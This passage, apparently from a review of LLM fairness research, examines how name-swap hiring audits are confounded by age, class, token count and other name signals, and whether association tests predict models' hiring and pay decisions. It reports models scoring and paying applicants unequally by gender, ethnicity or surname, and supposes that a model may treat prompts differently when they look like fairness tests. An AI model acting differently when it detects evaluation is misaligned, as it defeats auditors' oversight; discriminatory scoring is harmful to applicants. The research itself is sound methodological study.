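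Models may prefer older names simply because they know roughly how old people with those names are. Some of the quoted sentences mention a 45th birthday, a retirement account or a 20th high school reunion, which fit someone born in the 1980s better than someone born in the 2010s. A different mix of sentences could reverse the average preference. The result shows that models infer age from first names, which is enough to create a confound, but it doesn't show that they prefer older people.

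Age confounds a name-swap test if one group's names come from an earlier generation than another's. This is harder to notice when the list of names is old. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), an audit of language models in hiring, takes its first names from other researchers' extension of the list used in the 2004 résumé experiment. Its White first names include Todd, Lori and Misty, which were popular decades ago. Its White surnames include Yoder, Stoltzfus and Troyer, which are typical of Amish families, so a full name can also suggest a religion.

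### Social class

Birth records show that class and ethnicity are closely linked in first names but can be separated. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) used records of births in New York state from 1994 to 2012, which give the mother's ethnicity and education for each first name. Of the boys named DaQuan, 91.8% had Black mothers, as did 92.1% of those named Jabari. But only 12.8% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had been to college, compared with 56.8% of those who chose Jabari.

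If a model scored Jabari above DaQuan, the gap could be due to class or to another difference between the names, such as frequency or token count, but not to how strongly the records tie each name to Black families.

Gaddis asked 7,881 people which ethnic group they associated with names from a pool of 200. They recognised Black names as Black 91.8% of the time for names in the quarter with the least educated mothers, but only 59.5% of the time for names in the quarter with the most educated mothers. This makes it hard for testers to signal that someone is Black without also suggesting a lower social class, because names that suggest a higher class are often not recognised as Black.

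Surnames also affect how often people recognise the ethnicity a first name signals. People recognised Black first names 75.0% of the time when they stood alone, 82.5% with a typically Black surname and 66.5% with a typically White one. Two audits that use the same first names with different surnames can therefore differ in how strongly the names signal ethnicity.

Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred class from the names in their experiment. They relied partly on comparing callbacks with the education of mothers who had given their children those names, but employers may be wrong about who uses a name. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, measured such beliefs directly. In five surveys, 11,530 people gave 151,899 judgements of 1,000 full names. On average, they guessed that people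 with Black names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with White names, and they placed people with Hispanic names lower still.

In the last survey, Crabtree and colleagues reduced this gap by stating that the person had a high school diploma, a degree from a public university or a degree from an elite private one. People still assigned Black names to a lower class than White names with the same qualification, though the gap was much smaller for the elite degree. Readers may therefore not see two applicants with identical résumés as equal.

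Whether class is a confound depends on the path by which it affects the answer:

*name → ethnicity → assumed class → answer*

*name → class → answer*

On the first path, a reader decides that Lakisha is Black and assumes that she is poor because she is Black. Class is then a mediator, and its effect is part of the racial discrimination. On the second path, the reader associates the name itself with poorer families, which might also happen with a White name. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, in a 2024 critique discussed below, mention that Germans associate the name Kevin with a lower class. Crabtree and colleagues set out both views and reject neither. They advise researchers to decide which effect they want to measure and then survey people about the names before using them.

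### Familiarity, ease of reading and place of birth

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) checked several signals in one set of names and then used the same names to test language models. The set had 30 full names, five each for White, Black and Hispanic men and women. Ten volunteers rated every name without seeing anything else about the person.

The intended ethnic signal was perfectly clear, as the volunteers recognised the group in 100% of their ratings. The other signals varied with it:

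| Rating | White names | Black names | Hispanic names |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Familiarity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.01 | 3.95 |
| Ease of pronunciation (1 to 5) | 4.60 | 4.89 | 4.74 |

The volunteers associated Black names with lower social status in 56% of ratings and White names in none. They judged Hispanic names to belong to someone born abroad in 95% of ratings and the other names in none. Morla and colleagues therefore don't interpret their results for Hispanic names as effects of ethnicity, since a model might be reacting to the person's presumed immigrant status.

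They also asked four language models to rate the names. All four identified every group, but their ratings of class differed. One rated 93% of the Black names as lower status, while another rated none of them that way. So ratings by people can't replace a check on the specific model being tested. Class-related associations could also still affect the decisions of a model that doesn't name a class when asked.

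For the main test, Morla and colleagues attached the names to 48 short profiles of job applicants, borrowers and patients. Three Anthropic models and Llama 3.1 8B made 7,909 decisions and gave each person a score. The researchers also varied the instructions, for example by asking a model to decide at once or to reason first.

They had to correct an error in their own earlier draft before they could interpret the scores. A model may give slightly different scores when it receives the same prompt twice. They had compared the average difference between two such runs with the range from the lowest to the highest score among six names. But the range of six random numbers is larger than the difference between two of them even when there is no bias. For normally distributed noise,

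$$\frac{E[\text{range of 6}]}{E[\text{range of 2}]} = \frac{2.534}{1.128} \approx 2.25.$$

Their draft had reported a ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity, and almost all of it was this effect.

In the corrected analysis, the researchers shuffled the group labels within each profile 10,000 times and checked how often the shuffled group averages were as far apart as the real ones. Of 34 combinations of model, task and instruction, four showed a significant difference between groups, all in hiring rather than lending or medical triage. In each of the four, White men's names had the lowest average, 1.44 to 2.67 points below the highest group on a 100-point scale.

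Ease of reading could explain this small effect. The volunteers rated White men's names 4.54 for ease of pronunciation, against an average of 4.78 for the other five groups. The hardest name was Geoffrey Schroeder, at 3.1. The volunteers found Black names easiest, even though these had the most syllables and Morla and colleagues had expected White names to be easiest.

So they removed the two people called Schroeder and repeated the analysis. White men's names still had the lowest average in three of the four cases, and the effect grew in two. If hard-to-pronounce names had caused the low scores, removing the hardest should have shrunk the effect. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, since it tests one surname and keeps Guadalupe Hernandez, the second-hardest name. It also relies on how easily people pronounce a name, which may have little to do with how a model processes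 it.

The study also used only five names per group, so the test should be repeated with other names before anyone concludes that these models disfavour White men.

### Famous bearers

A model can also associate a first name with one particular person. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) lists associations with prominent people, which Shwartz and colleagues studied in 2020, among the known side effects of using names in tests. If a model's training data includes a lot about one Donald or Hillary, its answer about an unknown applicant with the same name may partly reflect that person. A tester can check for this by giving the model only the first name and seeing which surname it adds.

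Users sometimes want a model to associate a name with a particular person. An and Rudinger point out that a model should give different answers when asked when Adam Smith and Bessie Smith were born. In a hiring test, however, this association is a confound, and averaging over a whole group may hide it because it affects only a few names.

### Should testers treat names as demographic labels at all?

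The case against inferring gender or ethnicity from a name is that names are poor evidence of who someone is. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can know how often labels based on names are wrong without asking the people concerned. It cites a comparison of software's guesses of gender or ethnicity from names with the self-descriptions of nearly 20,000 authors. The guesses were wrong for 4.6% to 86% of them, depending on the tool. Errors in guessing ethnicity affected 55% to 75% of people who identified as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African, but under 10% of those who identified as White, Chinese or Korean.

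Some names suggest no particular group. Researchers who assign them to the most likely group make systematic errors, and leaving them out changes which people the study covers. What a name signals also depends on place and time. Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany. There is also an ethical objection that labeling gender by name misgenders transgender people and leaves out non-binary people.

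These arguments are strong against using names to classify real people, for example to count the women among a conference's authors. They are weaker against a name-swap test, because the applicant is fictitious and has no true identity to get wrong. The test depends on how the reader interprets the name. Employers treat applicants differently according to their names, as the 2004 résumé experiment showed, and a model can too. Gautam and colleagues accept that names may be a more valid measure of how others perceive someone than of who that person is.

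Models infer gender from first names. An and colleagues asked whether people with each of 470 first names were male or female, and report a correlation of 0.87 between the probability of "female" and the actual share of people with the name who are women, grouped into ten bands. Context can change this inference. When the prompt said that Jody was a nurse, the model's internal representation of the name became more feminine, and when it said that Jody was a comedian, it became more masculine. The job title in a hiring test can therefore change the gender a model associates with a name.

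Gaddis found that only 18.9% of Black children born in New York in those years had a first name that Black mothers chose more often than White mothers did. Most had names such as Anthony, Ashley or Joshua. A name-swap test that compares Greg with Jamal is therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat a Black applicant called Anthony, whose ethnicity might be apparent from something else on the résumé.

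The choice of name list matters too. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) uses three established lists of Black and White first names. No name appears in all three for any group. One list shares no Black names with either of the others, so two studies can both report a result for "Black names" without testing any of the same names.

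### Matching names on frequency and token count

The usual remedy is to compare names from different groups that are alike in other respects. A tester would collect names clearly associated with one group, then count how often each appears in a large text corpus and how many tokens each tested model splits it into. They would then pair names with similar frequencies and the same token count, and survey people about the class, age and origin each name suggests.

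Names have to be matched separately for each model, because two names with the same number of tokens in one model may have different numbers in another. "Nancy", for example, is one token for BERT but two for RoBERTa and GPT-2. Testers can avoid this by using only names that are a single token in every model, but they would have few to choose from, especially for Black women. Corpus counts are better than birth or voter records for matching names on frequency, because they are closer to what the model learned from.

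The matched names may also not be typical of their group. Few Black women's names are a single token, and those that are may be more familiar than the rest or more often shared with White women. If a tester finds no gap between these names and White women's names, a gap could still exist for the names that most tests use.

Whether to match names on frequency and token count depends on what is being tested. Differences in frequency and token count are confounds in a test of whether a model responds to ethnicity itself, so the test needs to remove them. In a test of whether a hiring system disadvantages Black applicants, they are part of how the disadvantage arises. As An and Rudinger note, proving that token count was the main cause would not make unequal treatment fair, though it might suggest a technical solution. If a system rejected applicants because a tokenizer splits their names, Black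 women would still lose jobs more often.

Testers can answer both questions by running the comparison twice, once with names sampled as they occur among real applicants and once with names matched on frequency and token count. If the gap is the same in both runs, neither is likely to explain it. If the gap disappears after matching, one of them may be the cause, but so may anything else that changed with the names, such as social class or how clearly they signal ethnicity.

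## Do associations with names and jobs predict what a model decides?

Associations with names and jobs only partly predict what a model decides. A model's associations between jobs and genders predict fairly well whether the gap for a given job will favour men or women. They are much worse at predicting which model will discriminate most, and several models with strong associations show almost no sign of them when scoring applicants.

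Researchers have given the same models a short association test and a longer, more realistic task to see whether results on the first predict results on the second. If training-data associations drove every result, a company could check which pronoun a model links with "engineer" instead of running a hiring audit.

### Short occupation tests and longer writing tasks

Lum and colleagues compared a short occupation test with three writing tasks, using the 40 WinoBias jobs in all four. In the short test, the model got only a job and the word "is", as in "accountant is". The researchers added up the model's next-word probabilities for 11 male words, such as "he" and "boy", did the same for 11 female words, and rescaled the two totals to sum to 1.

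The writing tasks were a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job, a profile of a fictional worker who uses a product, and a paragraph for someone learning English. A text counted as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male.

For each job $o$, let $d_o$ be the male share minus the female share, and let $t_o$ be $+1$ for a male-typed job and $-1$ for a female-typed one. The three scores are

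$$\text{neutrality} = \frac{1}{40}\sum_o |d_o|, \qquad \text{skew} = \frac{1}{40}\sum_o d_o, \qquad \text{stereotype} = \frac{1}{40}\sum_o t_o d_o.$$

Because half the jobs are male-typed, skew measures a general preference for one gender ($g$ in the example of the two made-up models), and the stereotype score measures the link between jobs and genders ($k$).

Lum and colleagues ranked seven models by each score: three sizes of Llama-2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM. The table gives the correlation between the ranking from the short test and the ranking from each writing task, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

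| Writing task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. Using the short test to pick the least biased size of Llama-2 on neutrality, skew and stereotype would have been right in three of the nine comparisons, no better than guessing. Using it to pick among all seven models would have been wrong in all nine, though guessing would also miss all nine about a quarter of the time.

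Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the three values above 0.5 could reflect a real relationship. Each model wrote at least 30 texts per job, which keeps the standard error of the skew score below 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, so random variation between texts isn't the problem.

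A bigger problem is the short test itself. Gendered words rarely come straight after "accountant is", so the score depends on a few unlikely continuations. The researchers also used chat models, which were post-trained to answer requests rather than finish fragments. When Lum and colleagues reworded the prompts for Llama-2, the results varied more between versions of the short test than between versions of any one writing task, and a measure this sensitive to wording can't predict anything well.

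The study is therefore stronger evidence against this kind of short test than against associations as a cause. Chen and colleagues found that ranking jobs by the characters in models' stories gave an order close to that of human stereotypes, which would be hard to explain if associations didn't affect the stories. But Lum and colleagues found no match between the short test and longer texts in Llama-2, even job by job, so the short test missed whatever order the jobs had in the longer texts.

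Results on one writing task also failed to predict results on another. The correlations between rankings from different tasks, averaged over the three scores, were between 0.04 and 0.18. A teacher who wants balanced English exercises can't rely on a test that uses bedtime stories, even though both involve the same jobs and the same model.

These tasks all measure which gender a model assigns to a person when the prompt doesn't indicate one. None of them involves a decision about a person, such as hiring, where a model can usually infer the applicant's gender.

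### Elite surnames and decisions

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) measures associations and decisions separately in eight models. "Leakage" means that a surname changes a decision although the evidence about the applicant stays the same. The study uses surnames from Chile, where earlier research on more than four million Santiago residents found that certain surnames cluster in wealthy neighbourhoods.

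The study used ten elite surnames, ten common ones and ten rare ones with no particular status. Elite surnames tend to be unusual, so a model might react to their rarity rather than their status. The rare names control for this frequency problem, which also affects first names.

Abdullah X measured the association by having each model spread exactly 100 points over possible universities or schools, ordered by prestige, for a person with a given surname. The association score is the number of points on high-status options for elite surnames minus the points on those options for common surnames. In another version of the question, the model could reply that a surname doesn't give enough information to answer.

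To test decisions, Abdullah X wrote 192 profiles for university admission, hiring, research fellowships and legal aid. Each model scored every profile once without a name, once with an elite surname and once with a common one. The table gives the difference between elite and common surnames in both tests. Decision effects are in standard deviations, and the last column shows how often a model guessed status from an elite surname when it could decline.

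| Model | Association (points) | Decision effect | Guessed when free to decline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.10 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.60 | +0.002 | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +41.75 | −0.002 | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.80 | −0.049 | 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +36.85 | +0.031 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +10.00 | −0.021 | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.00 | +0.095 | 5% |
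| GPT-5.4 Nano | +6.00 | −0.034 | 0% |

Elite surnames also got more high-status points than rare ones in all eight models, so rarity doesn't explain the associations. In the two models with the strongest associations, the names had almost no effect on decisions. The largest effect in favour of elite names came from Llama 4 Maverick, whose association was among the weakest.

Across eight models, the correlation between association and decision effect was 0.201, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.59 to 0.79. That interval is too wide to show whether associations predict decisions. The correlation could not have been informative anyway, because nearly all the decision effects were close to zero, leaving hardly any discrimination to predict. The near-zero effects are better evidence than the correlation. For five models, Abdullah X could conclude statistically that any effect was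 smaller than 0.10 standard deviations. The estimates for the other three were too imprecise or too close to that limit to support the same conclusion.

Even a gap of 0.10 standard deviations between two groups could matter at a cut-off. If scores follow a normal distribution and half the applicants pass, the groups' pass rates would differ by about 4 percentage points. The estimates for the five models are 0.031 or less, well below the limit, and would produce a difference of about 1 point at most.

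The surname could add little to a model's decision, because each profile listed four kinds of relevant evidence and the main instructions specified the weight of each. Gemini's scores ranked the profiles almost exactly as the formula based on those weights did, with a correlation of 0.996. Abdullah X also ran a version without the weights and found no clear advantage for elite names. But the profiles in that version contained equally complete evidence, so the study can't show what happens when a model has little information about an applicant.

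Qwen scored profiles with names lower than profiles without them, by 2.74 points for elite surnames, 3.28 for common ones and 5.81 for rare ones. The larger drop for rare surnames is consistent with a frequency effect, but rare surnames appeared in fewer profiles and the estimate is imprecise.

Abdullah X planned to repeat the runs, try prompts in English and check a second provider for DeepSeek, but cancelled all three when spending passed a preset limit of $6.75. The results therefore cover only one set of prompts. They agree with AgentFairBench, in which four models recognised every ethnic group from names but seldom scored the groups differently.

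### Scoring one applicant or choosing between two

In 2025, Bai and colleagues paired a word-association test with a decision test. According to Keita and colleagues' summary, they found that models that pass explicit tests of bias still show stereotypes when they compare two candidates. This is the opposite of the mismatch in Abdullah X's study, where a strong association had no visible effect on decisions.

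The format of the decision may explain part of the disagreement, because an association too weak to change most scores can still determine which of two applicants a model chooses. Suppose a model's estimate for a man is always 0.1 points higher than its estimate for an equally good woman. If the model scores them separately in whole points, the scores will be the same about 90% of the time. If it has to choose one, it can choose the man every time.

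In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) used two formats to test 18 models with 100 job descriptions from Singapore. In the first, a model compared two résumés and either chose one or declared a tie. In the second, it scored 41 equally qualified versions of a résumé for each job, and a version succeeded only if it got the top score. The second format magnifies small differences, because a version fails whether it scores one point below the best or 20.

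Both formats produced gaps between groups, favoring résumés that suggested Chinese or Caucasian men. When Tan and colleagues had the models explain their reasoning in two or three sentences before answering, the gaps didn't consistently shrink, and for some models they grew.

The right test format depends on how the decision is made. An employer who ranks hundreds of applicants and interviews the top ten needs a test in which small differences count. Scoring each applicant separately better matches a scholarship that goes to everyone above a fixed standard.

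### Gaps that reverse from job to job

The clearest sign of occupational associations in hiring decisions comes from *Automating inequality?*, which *PNAS* published in November 2026. Elass (2024), in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, had registered the plan for the experiment at Bocconi University. Language models would write and then screen job applications, with prompts that described the job seeker as a woman, as a man, or without mentioning gender.

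The researchers generated 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the US labour market. In a Russian news report on the study, *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, Antipov (2026) lists six models: OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the French model Mistral Large 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek 3.2.

Averaged over all occupations, women and men got almost the same scores. But women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where at most 10% of workers are women, and higher by about the same amount where more than 80% are. In the notation of the made-up models, $g$ is close to zero and $k$ is about 2.7% at the extremes, so this is a real example of Model A.

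An association account predicts this pattern, which a general preference for men or women can't produce. The pattern doesn't show whether the models learned it from word counts, labour statistics or people's beliefs about jobs, because these three sources largely agree.

In a simulated shortlist, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to be selected in the most male-dominated occupations. If half the applicants passed and scores followed a normal distribution, this would correspond to a gap of about 0.12 standard deviations, only slightly above the 0.10 that Abdullah X set as the limit for a practically small effect.

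Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found a similar pattern in Mexico when they had a language model evaluate more than 14,000 synthetic CVs in six occupational categories, changing only the name and the stated gender. Women's CVs for jobs such as truck driver scored higher when changed to present the applicant as a man, and men's CVs for nursing and primary school teaching scored higher when changed to present the applicant as a woman.

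Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, argues in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that this explains why earlier hiring studies contradicted one another, since opposite gaps cancel out in an average. That probably explains some of the contradictions, but it doesn't explain the audit by Gao and colleagues, in which models favoured different genders on the same job postings.

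Unlike the differences in scores, the differences in recommended pay didn't cancel out across jobs. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models in the Bocconi study recommended paying women 1.6% less on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. The difference reached about $186 in occupations where the real pay gap is especially wide.

Associations other than those between gender and occupation could still cause a model to recommend lower salaries for women. Text about work links women with lower pay in most occupations, including many where most workers are women. A pronoun test with nurses and engineers would miss that link, so it might predict a model's scores for applicants but be little help in predicting the salaries it recommends.

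### What does an explicit label remove, and what does it add?

An explicit label, such as "the applicant is a woman", avoids most of the problems with first names. The same few words appear in every prompt, so token count and frequency don't vary between applicants. The label also doesn't suggest that the applicant is old, poor or born abroad, as a particular name can.

Using a label such as "woman" instead of names separates the effect of the group from the effect of particular names, but it doesn't remove the associations with women in general that a model learned from its training text. Only a group that never appears in that text avoids such associations, which is the idea behind hiring games with made-up groups.

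The two kinds of cue can be compared with a simple formula. Let $L$ be the change in a model's answer when the prompt says "woman" instead of "man". Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities the model gives to Emily and Greg being women. If its answer changes in proportion to that probability, then swapping the names should change the answer by

$$N = (q_1 - q_2)\,L + R,$$

where $R$ is the effect of everything else that differs between the names. Suppose the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, and the label "woman" lowers a salary by $80. The names should then lower it by $72, and any other result means that $R$ is not zero.

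The Bocconi researchers made this comparison for pay. When names replaced stated gender, five of the six models still recommended lower pay for women in occupations with wide pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 tended to do the opposite. If GPT 5.4 recommended lower pay for women when the prompt stated their gender, a weak signal from the names can't explain the reversal, because a weaker signal makes $q_1 - q_2$ smaller, which shrinks the gap without changing its sign. In that case, either the names or the gender label must have introduced another influence.

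A label might signal that the prompt is a fairness test. Applicants in the United States rarely write "I am a woman" on a résumé, and post-training may have taught a model to be careful with such sentences. Its answer would then show how it behaves when gender is conspicuous, and it might respond differently to a name on an ordinary application.

Indirect evidence suggests that a model that has learned to avoid bias in one kind of test can still show it in another. Keita and colleagues cite research that found less bias on explicit attributes such as gender and race in recent models, and Tan and colleagues note that the same research still found bias related to applicants' education. Abdullah X's results are also consistent with this. GPT-5.4 Mini never guessed a person's status from a surname when it could decline, but it gave elite surnames 40.80 more points than common ones when it had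 to answer.

In the Bocconi results, an instruction to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing, even though it makes the purpose of the test obvious. The models also recommended lower pay for women when the prompt stated their gender. Both results count against the strong claim that recognising a fairness test is enough to make a model treat people equally. GPT 5.4 also recommended higher pay for women when the prompt gave only their names, whereas caution about a fairness test would make women do better with explicit gender labels. A direct test would measure how often models mention a possible fairness test under each kind of cue, and whether the pay gap is smaller when they do.

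Labels that look natural on a résumé can convey more than gender. Keita and colleagues put a name, an honorific and pronouns at the top of each résumé, as in "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)". "Mrs." shows that a woman is married, while "Mr." doesn't show whether a man is. They found that this mattered for salary only in GPT-3.5, the oldest of their five models.

The main result combines these cues with descriptive wording. The male versions described the applicant with words such as "decisive" and "technical lead", and the female versions used words such as "empathetic" and "people manager". Every model's average salary estimate was higher for the male version, whether the prompt cast the model as a regular recruiter or a senior HR expert. The gap ranged from 0.98% to 2.82%, and was $899 for GPT-4o-mini as a regular recruiter.

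Keita and colleagues used 300 résumés and four models to separate the effect of a male name, honorific and pronouns from the effect of male-coded wording. When both versions of a résumé used the same descriptive wording, the male name, honorific and pronouns raised the estimate in three of the four models acting as a regular recruiter, but in only one acting as a senior HR expert. Male-coded wording raised it in all eight combinations of model and role. Where the name and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

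The rest may have little to do with gender. A model could estimate a higher salary for a "technical lead" than for a "people manager", whoever the applicant is, because the job titles differ. That would still disadvantage women if people more often describe them in terms like "people manager", but the mechanism would differ from marking down a woman who has the same description as a man.

The same difficulty affects ethnicity. Keita and colleagues had four models guess the ethnic group from the complete set of cues. The models identified Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but White versions in only 8% of answers, mostly because they replied that they couldn't tell. Comparing "White" and "Black" versions therefore partly means comparing applicants with no clear ethnicity to applicants with one. An explicit label would make both equally clear, but a White applicant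 would almost never include one.

### Hobbies and languages instead of names

Removing the name from a résumé doesn't hide the applicant's group. Tan and colleagues left out names and pronouns and added only languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. One version might mention building custom PCs and another baking pastries, with the same qualifications. They deliberately chose stereotypical examples, which makes the groups easier to recognise than on most real résumés.

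Models identified gender with F1 scores of 0.911 to 0.980 and ethnicity with scores of 0.925 to 0.997, where 1 is perfect. They could infer ethnicity from languages and gender from hobbies and activities. Without any of these details, Gemini 3 Flash's score for ethnicity fell from 0.972 to 0.130, close to the 0.10 a model would get by always guessing the same one of the four groups.

The Bocconi study found a similar pattern in résumés the models wrote themselves. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier could still tell from the wording 81% of the time whether a résumé had been written for a woman or a man. Résumés for women emphasized friendliness and willingness to help colleagues more. The models also scored the same résumé differently when only the stated gender changed, so a woman could be disadvantaged by both the wording of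 her résumé and her stated gender.

These indirect cues avoid the oddity of explicit labels and the token-count problem with names, but they bring back the problem of $R$. Tan and colleagues' male versions mention a robotics club and chess. A robotics club suggests technical skill as well as gender, and a recruiter for an engineering job might reasonably value it. Tan and colleagues excluded jobs that required a particular language and tested whether it mattered how relevant the details were to the job, since a difference in how a model treats two hobbies doesn't necessarily reflect gender.

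The mix of jobs is a strength of their study. A quarter of the job descriptions were for male-dominated occupations, a quarter for female-dominated ones and half for neutral ones, so stereotypes about jobs should have cancelled out if they were equally strong in both directions. An advantage for Chinese and Caucasian men suggests a cause other than the links between jobs and genders, although the hobbies themselves could be that cause.

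### Gaps that occupational stereotypes don't explain

Associations with jobs do not easily explain some hiring results. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés in which leading models favoured women overall and disadvantaged Black men. A link between jobs and genders would affect Black and White men applying for the same job equally, so the disadvantage for Black men must come from an association that involves race, such as the link between some names and violence that An and Rudinger looked for, or from a preference with another source.

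*JobFair* (2024) made male, female and neutral versions of each résumé and found that seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry. Pretraining text in which most jobs appear more often with men wouldn't obviously produce this bias. Post-training is one possible source. *JobFair* raises the possibility of "overdebiasing", in which efforts to remove a bias against women create one against men.

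Instructions alone can produce such a shift. When the Bocconi researchers told models to favour women, women's scores rose by more than 20%, over seven times the largest gap that job stereotypes produced. The rise occurred regardless of occupation, as it would with a general preference. Keita and colleagues also cite Karvonen and Marks (2025), who added realistic details to hiring prompts and found that interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. If training has a similar effect to an instruction, it could easily outweigh the job stereotypes a model has learned, and the size of the shift would depend on the developer.

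*JobFair* also offers a way to check how an association affects a decision, by distinguishing statistical bias, which shrinks when the model is given more information about the applicant, from taste-based bias, which doesn't. For example, a model that infers experience from the word "woman" when the résumé omits it should stop doing so once the résumé states it.

In the Bocconi study, more detail about education and experience reduced the differences between the résumés that models wrote for women and men, but it didn't remove the differences in scoring. By *JobFair*'s criterion, the writing looks at least partly like statistical bias and the scoring looks more like taste-based bias. But a gap that remains after adding information could still come from the training text. A model may have learned from the wording of that text to give women lower scores in male-dominated jobs, without estimating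 their experience. In that case, no amount of detail on the résumé would correct the gap.

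## What do tests with invented groups show?

Language models can sort people from invented groups into different jobs, so unequal treatment doesn't require an association with the group learned from training data. In the most detailed test of this kind, models sorted people more strictly than human players did. But invented names are not always neutral. One model in that test gave the same groups the same kinds of jobs in most games, as it might if it already had associations with the names.

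### The hiring game

*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a game from psychology. The model plays a consultant to the mayor of Toma City, a fictional town whose residents come from four ancestral villages called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The town has 20 kinds of job, which psychologists had sorted into four classes of five by how capable (competence) and how trustworthy (warmth) people think the workers are.

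| | High warmth | Low warmth |
|---|---|---|
| High competence | Doctor, teacher | Lawyer, banker |
| Low competence | Childcare aide, waiter | Janitor, cashier |

In each of 40 rounds, the model sees one vacancy and one applicant from each of four villages, and recommends one of the applicants. It then learns whether that person was a good fit, and earns a point if so. The model isn't told that every applicant has the same 90% chance of success in every job. Any strategy will therefore earn about 36 points, and there are no real differences between the villages to learn.

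The model can still come to favor one group for certain kinds of work. Suppose the first vacancy is for a doctor, and the model picks the Tufa applicant, who succeeds. When a job for a veterinarian comes up, the model has one good result for Tufas in similar work and none for anyone else. If it picks a Tufa again, that person will probably succeed too. The model gets no evidence that a Weki would have done just as well, because it gets results only for the people it hires.

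The game comes from *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, by Bai, Griffiths and Fiske, whose experiments had 1,310 participants. Some chose applicants and saw how well they did, while others watched the mayor choose at random. Bai and colleagues also simulated players with a short algorithm that estimates how well each group does, with a margin of uncertainty, and usually picks the group that looks best. The algorithm started with no information about any group and used no language. It still spread its choices much less evenly than random selection, and its estimates of the four groups diverged. An earlier paper, *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, made the same argument for a simpler case, in which one rewarding encounter discourages people from trying alternatives that are equally good or better.

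The simulation was not trained on any text, so if it can produce this pattern, a language model doesn't need stereotypes from its training text to produce it either.

### How strictly did the models separate the groups?

Wu and colleagues measure separation with a stratification index. For each group $g$, let $p_{gj}$ be the share of its hires that went to job class $j$. The entropy of these shares is

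$$H_g = -\sum_{j} p_{gj}\log_2 p_{gj},$$

which is 2 when a group's hires are spread evenly over the four classes and 0 when they are all in one. The index is 2 minus the average entropy of the four groups, so 0 means no separation and 2 means that each group has only one class of job. When the four classes come up equally often, it equals the mutual information between group and job class, which is the average PMI of the two over all hires.

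A few examples make the scale easier to read. The index below is for one group with ten hires.

| Hires in each of the four classes | Index |
|---|---:|
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.03 |
| 5, 3, 1, 1 | 0.31 |
| 7, 2, 1, 0 | 0.84 |
| 8, 2, 0, 0 | 1.28 |
| 9, 1, 0, 0 | 1.53 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 2.00 |

Random hiring scores 0.25 rather than 0 because chance rarely spreads ten hires evenly across the classes. The human players averaged 0.84, which is the score for seven hires in one class, two in another and one in a third.

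Wu and colleagues ran 30 games for each combination of model and prompt. One prompt asked for an immediate answer, and another asked the model to reason first. The table also includes run-to-run variation, which is higher when a group's jobs differ more from game to game.

| Player | Stratification | Run-to-run variation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random assignment | 0.25 | – |
| People | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning first | 0.89 | 0.50 |
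| Average of the frontier models | 1.39 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, immediate answer | 1.79 | 0.30 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 | 0.48 |

"Frontier" means the newest model the study tested from each family, and these models are now well behind the best available. All of them scored above the human average, although Qwen's margin was within its error. Within each family, newer and larger models separated the groups more. Claude 3 Haiku scored at about the level of random hiring, while Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times as high.

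The trend seems to have continued. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* reports that newer models stratified more than their predecessors, and lists GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as the newest models in the research.

Models that did better on BBQ, the multiple-choice bias test, did worse in the hiring game. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that single-question tests miss biases that develop over many decisions. Reasoning ability could also explain it. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ rankings resemble rankings on reasoning benchmarks. A model good at drawing conclusions from little evidence would do well on BBQ and would also find patterns in ten hires that succeeded by chance.

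### Do the invented names carry associations?

Variation between runs tests whether the invented names are neutral. If a model associated "Tufa" with doctors, Tufas would become doctors in game after game. Without any such association, the jobs that Tufas get should depend on the order of the vacancies and the luck of the early results, which change every time.

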